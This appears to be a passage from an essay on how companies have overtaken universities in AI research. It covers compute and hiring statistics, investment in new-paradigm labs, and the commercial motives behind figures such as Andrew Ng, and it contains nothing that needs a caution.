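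Hou (2021) reports in *This A.I. entrepreneur is working to bring machine learning to more industries* that when Ng asked the audience at a manufacturing conference how many pictures their systems used, most said about 50 or fewer. His advice had changed largely because his customers had changed. Google and Baidu had far more data than small networks could use, while factories had to make the most of a few pictures.

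The product loop gave developers of early language models little advantage, though, because much of the training text was on the public web, where anyone could collect it. Computing power was the scarce resource, and fewer organisations had enough of it.

### Universities and computing power

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* gathers evidence that companies have overtaken universities.

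| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs hired by companies | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models built by companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks led by companies, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

In 2021, companies' image recognition models were on average 29 times larger than universities'. Canada's public computing service could meet only about 20% of academic requests for graphics chips. According to Stanford's AI Index, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023, though universities still produced more of the most cited papers.

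A planned US program to give academics computing power and data would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spent nearly four times that on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

The gap affects which questions researchers study. Nur Ahmed, one of the researchers behind these figures, said that many academics he spoke to had dropped lines of research because they couldn't compete with companies, according to Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*. Brookings cites a 2020 analysis by Joel Klinger and colleagues, which found that company researchers tend to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing, and do less work on other methods, ethics and health. The analysis also found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that papers involving companies receive about twice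 as many citations as others, so companies' choices of topic influence other researchers'.

None of this proves that companies caused the narrowing. Researchers may have moved to deep learning because it worked better, and companies may have hired them because they had made that move. Companies have also produced many new ideas, including the transformer at Google and AlphaZero at DeepMind. But companies' share of influential papers has grown. Birhane and colleagues found that 24% of the highly cited papers they studied from 2008 and 2009 had an author at a company, compared with 55% of those from 2018 and 2019.

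Academics who can't afford scale have a reason to look for methods that need less of it, such as Lake and colleagues' system for learning characters. But a university group might invent something as good as the transformer and be unable to prove it, because the advantage of such a design appears mainly at large scale.

### Money for new learning principles

Since 2024, investors have put large sums into companies that promise new ways of learning, according to company announcements and press reports.

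| Company | Money raised | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | $1 billion in 2024, $2 billion in 2025 | Build a safe superintelligence, with no other product first |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | $1.1 billion in 2026 | Learn from experience without human data |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | $1.03 billion in 2026 | Build world models that can reason and plan |
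| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million in 2026 | Train capable models on far less data |

Safe Superintelligence only partly belongs in this group, because it aims to build a particular kind of machine and Sutskever has kept his ideas about how to do so private. Investors nevertheless valued the company at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. Such investments suggest that well-known researchers can now raise a lot of money to work outside the mainstream. A graduate student with the same idea would probably find it harder to raise money, since three of the four companies have founders who were already famous for earlier successes, several of which used a great deal of computing.

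The four companies together raised about $5.3 billion, a little over half of what Anthropic spent on computing in that one quarter. This overstates the difference in research budgets because Anthropic also uses its computers to serve customers. Sutskever made the same point about larger rivals in his interview with Patel, saying that the gap in research money is much smaller once they have paid for serving users and developing products. Most of the industry's money still goes to scaling methods that already work, which is reasonable for companies that can sell the results now. Investors in a new learning principle may wait years and get nothing, but could make a fortune if it works.

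### Who stands to gain

Ng has a commercial interest in his current advice. In November 2021, he told Fortune's conference that data-centric AI would let manufacturers use machine learning with small datasets. His company Landing AI, which sells software for doing this, had just raised $57 million. *AI Transformation Playbook* ends by recommending "great partners" and offering Landing AI's help. DeepLearning.AI, his education company, also benefits when people believe that applying existing methods is a good career.

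Others in the data business cite Ng for their own purposes. Scale AI sells data services to AI developers, and its *Doing the Data Work to Mitigate Data Cascades* (2021) quotes Ng on the importance of preparing data and draws on Sambasivan and colleagues' study. Much of the research on corporate influence comes from an MIT project led by Neil Thompson, which itself lists Accenture, Microsoft and IBM among its funders.

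LeCun, Silver and Sutton now run companies that would benefit if investors lost confidence in language models. Some investors have backed both approaches. The venture firm Sequoia has invested in both OpenAI and Ineffable Intelligence, and Nvidia can sell chips whichever approach succeeds.

The order of events helps in judging how far money shaped these views. LeCun published his plan for world models three years before he left Meta to start AMI Labs, and Sutton had been working on learning from experience for four decades before Oak Lab. Ng also came to believe in scale before Google hired him, through experiments at Stanford. But he began his campaign for data-centric AI more than three years after founding Landing AI, which makes a commercial motive more plausible. However, working with factories is also how he would have learned that they had only 50 pictures.
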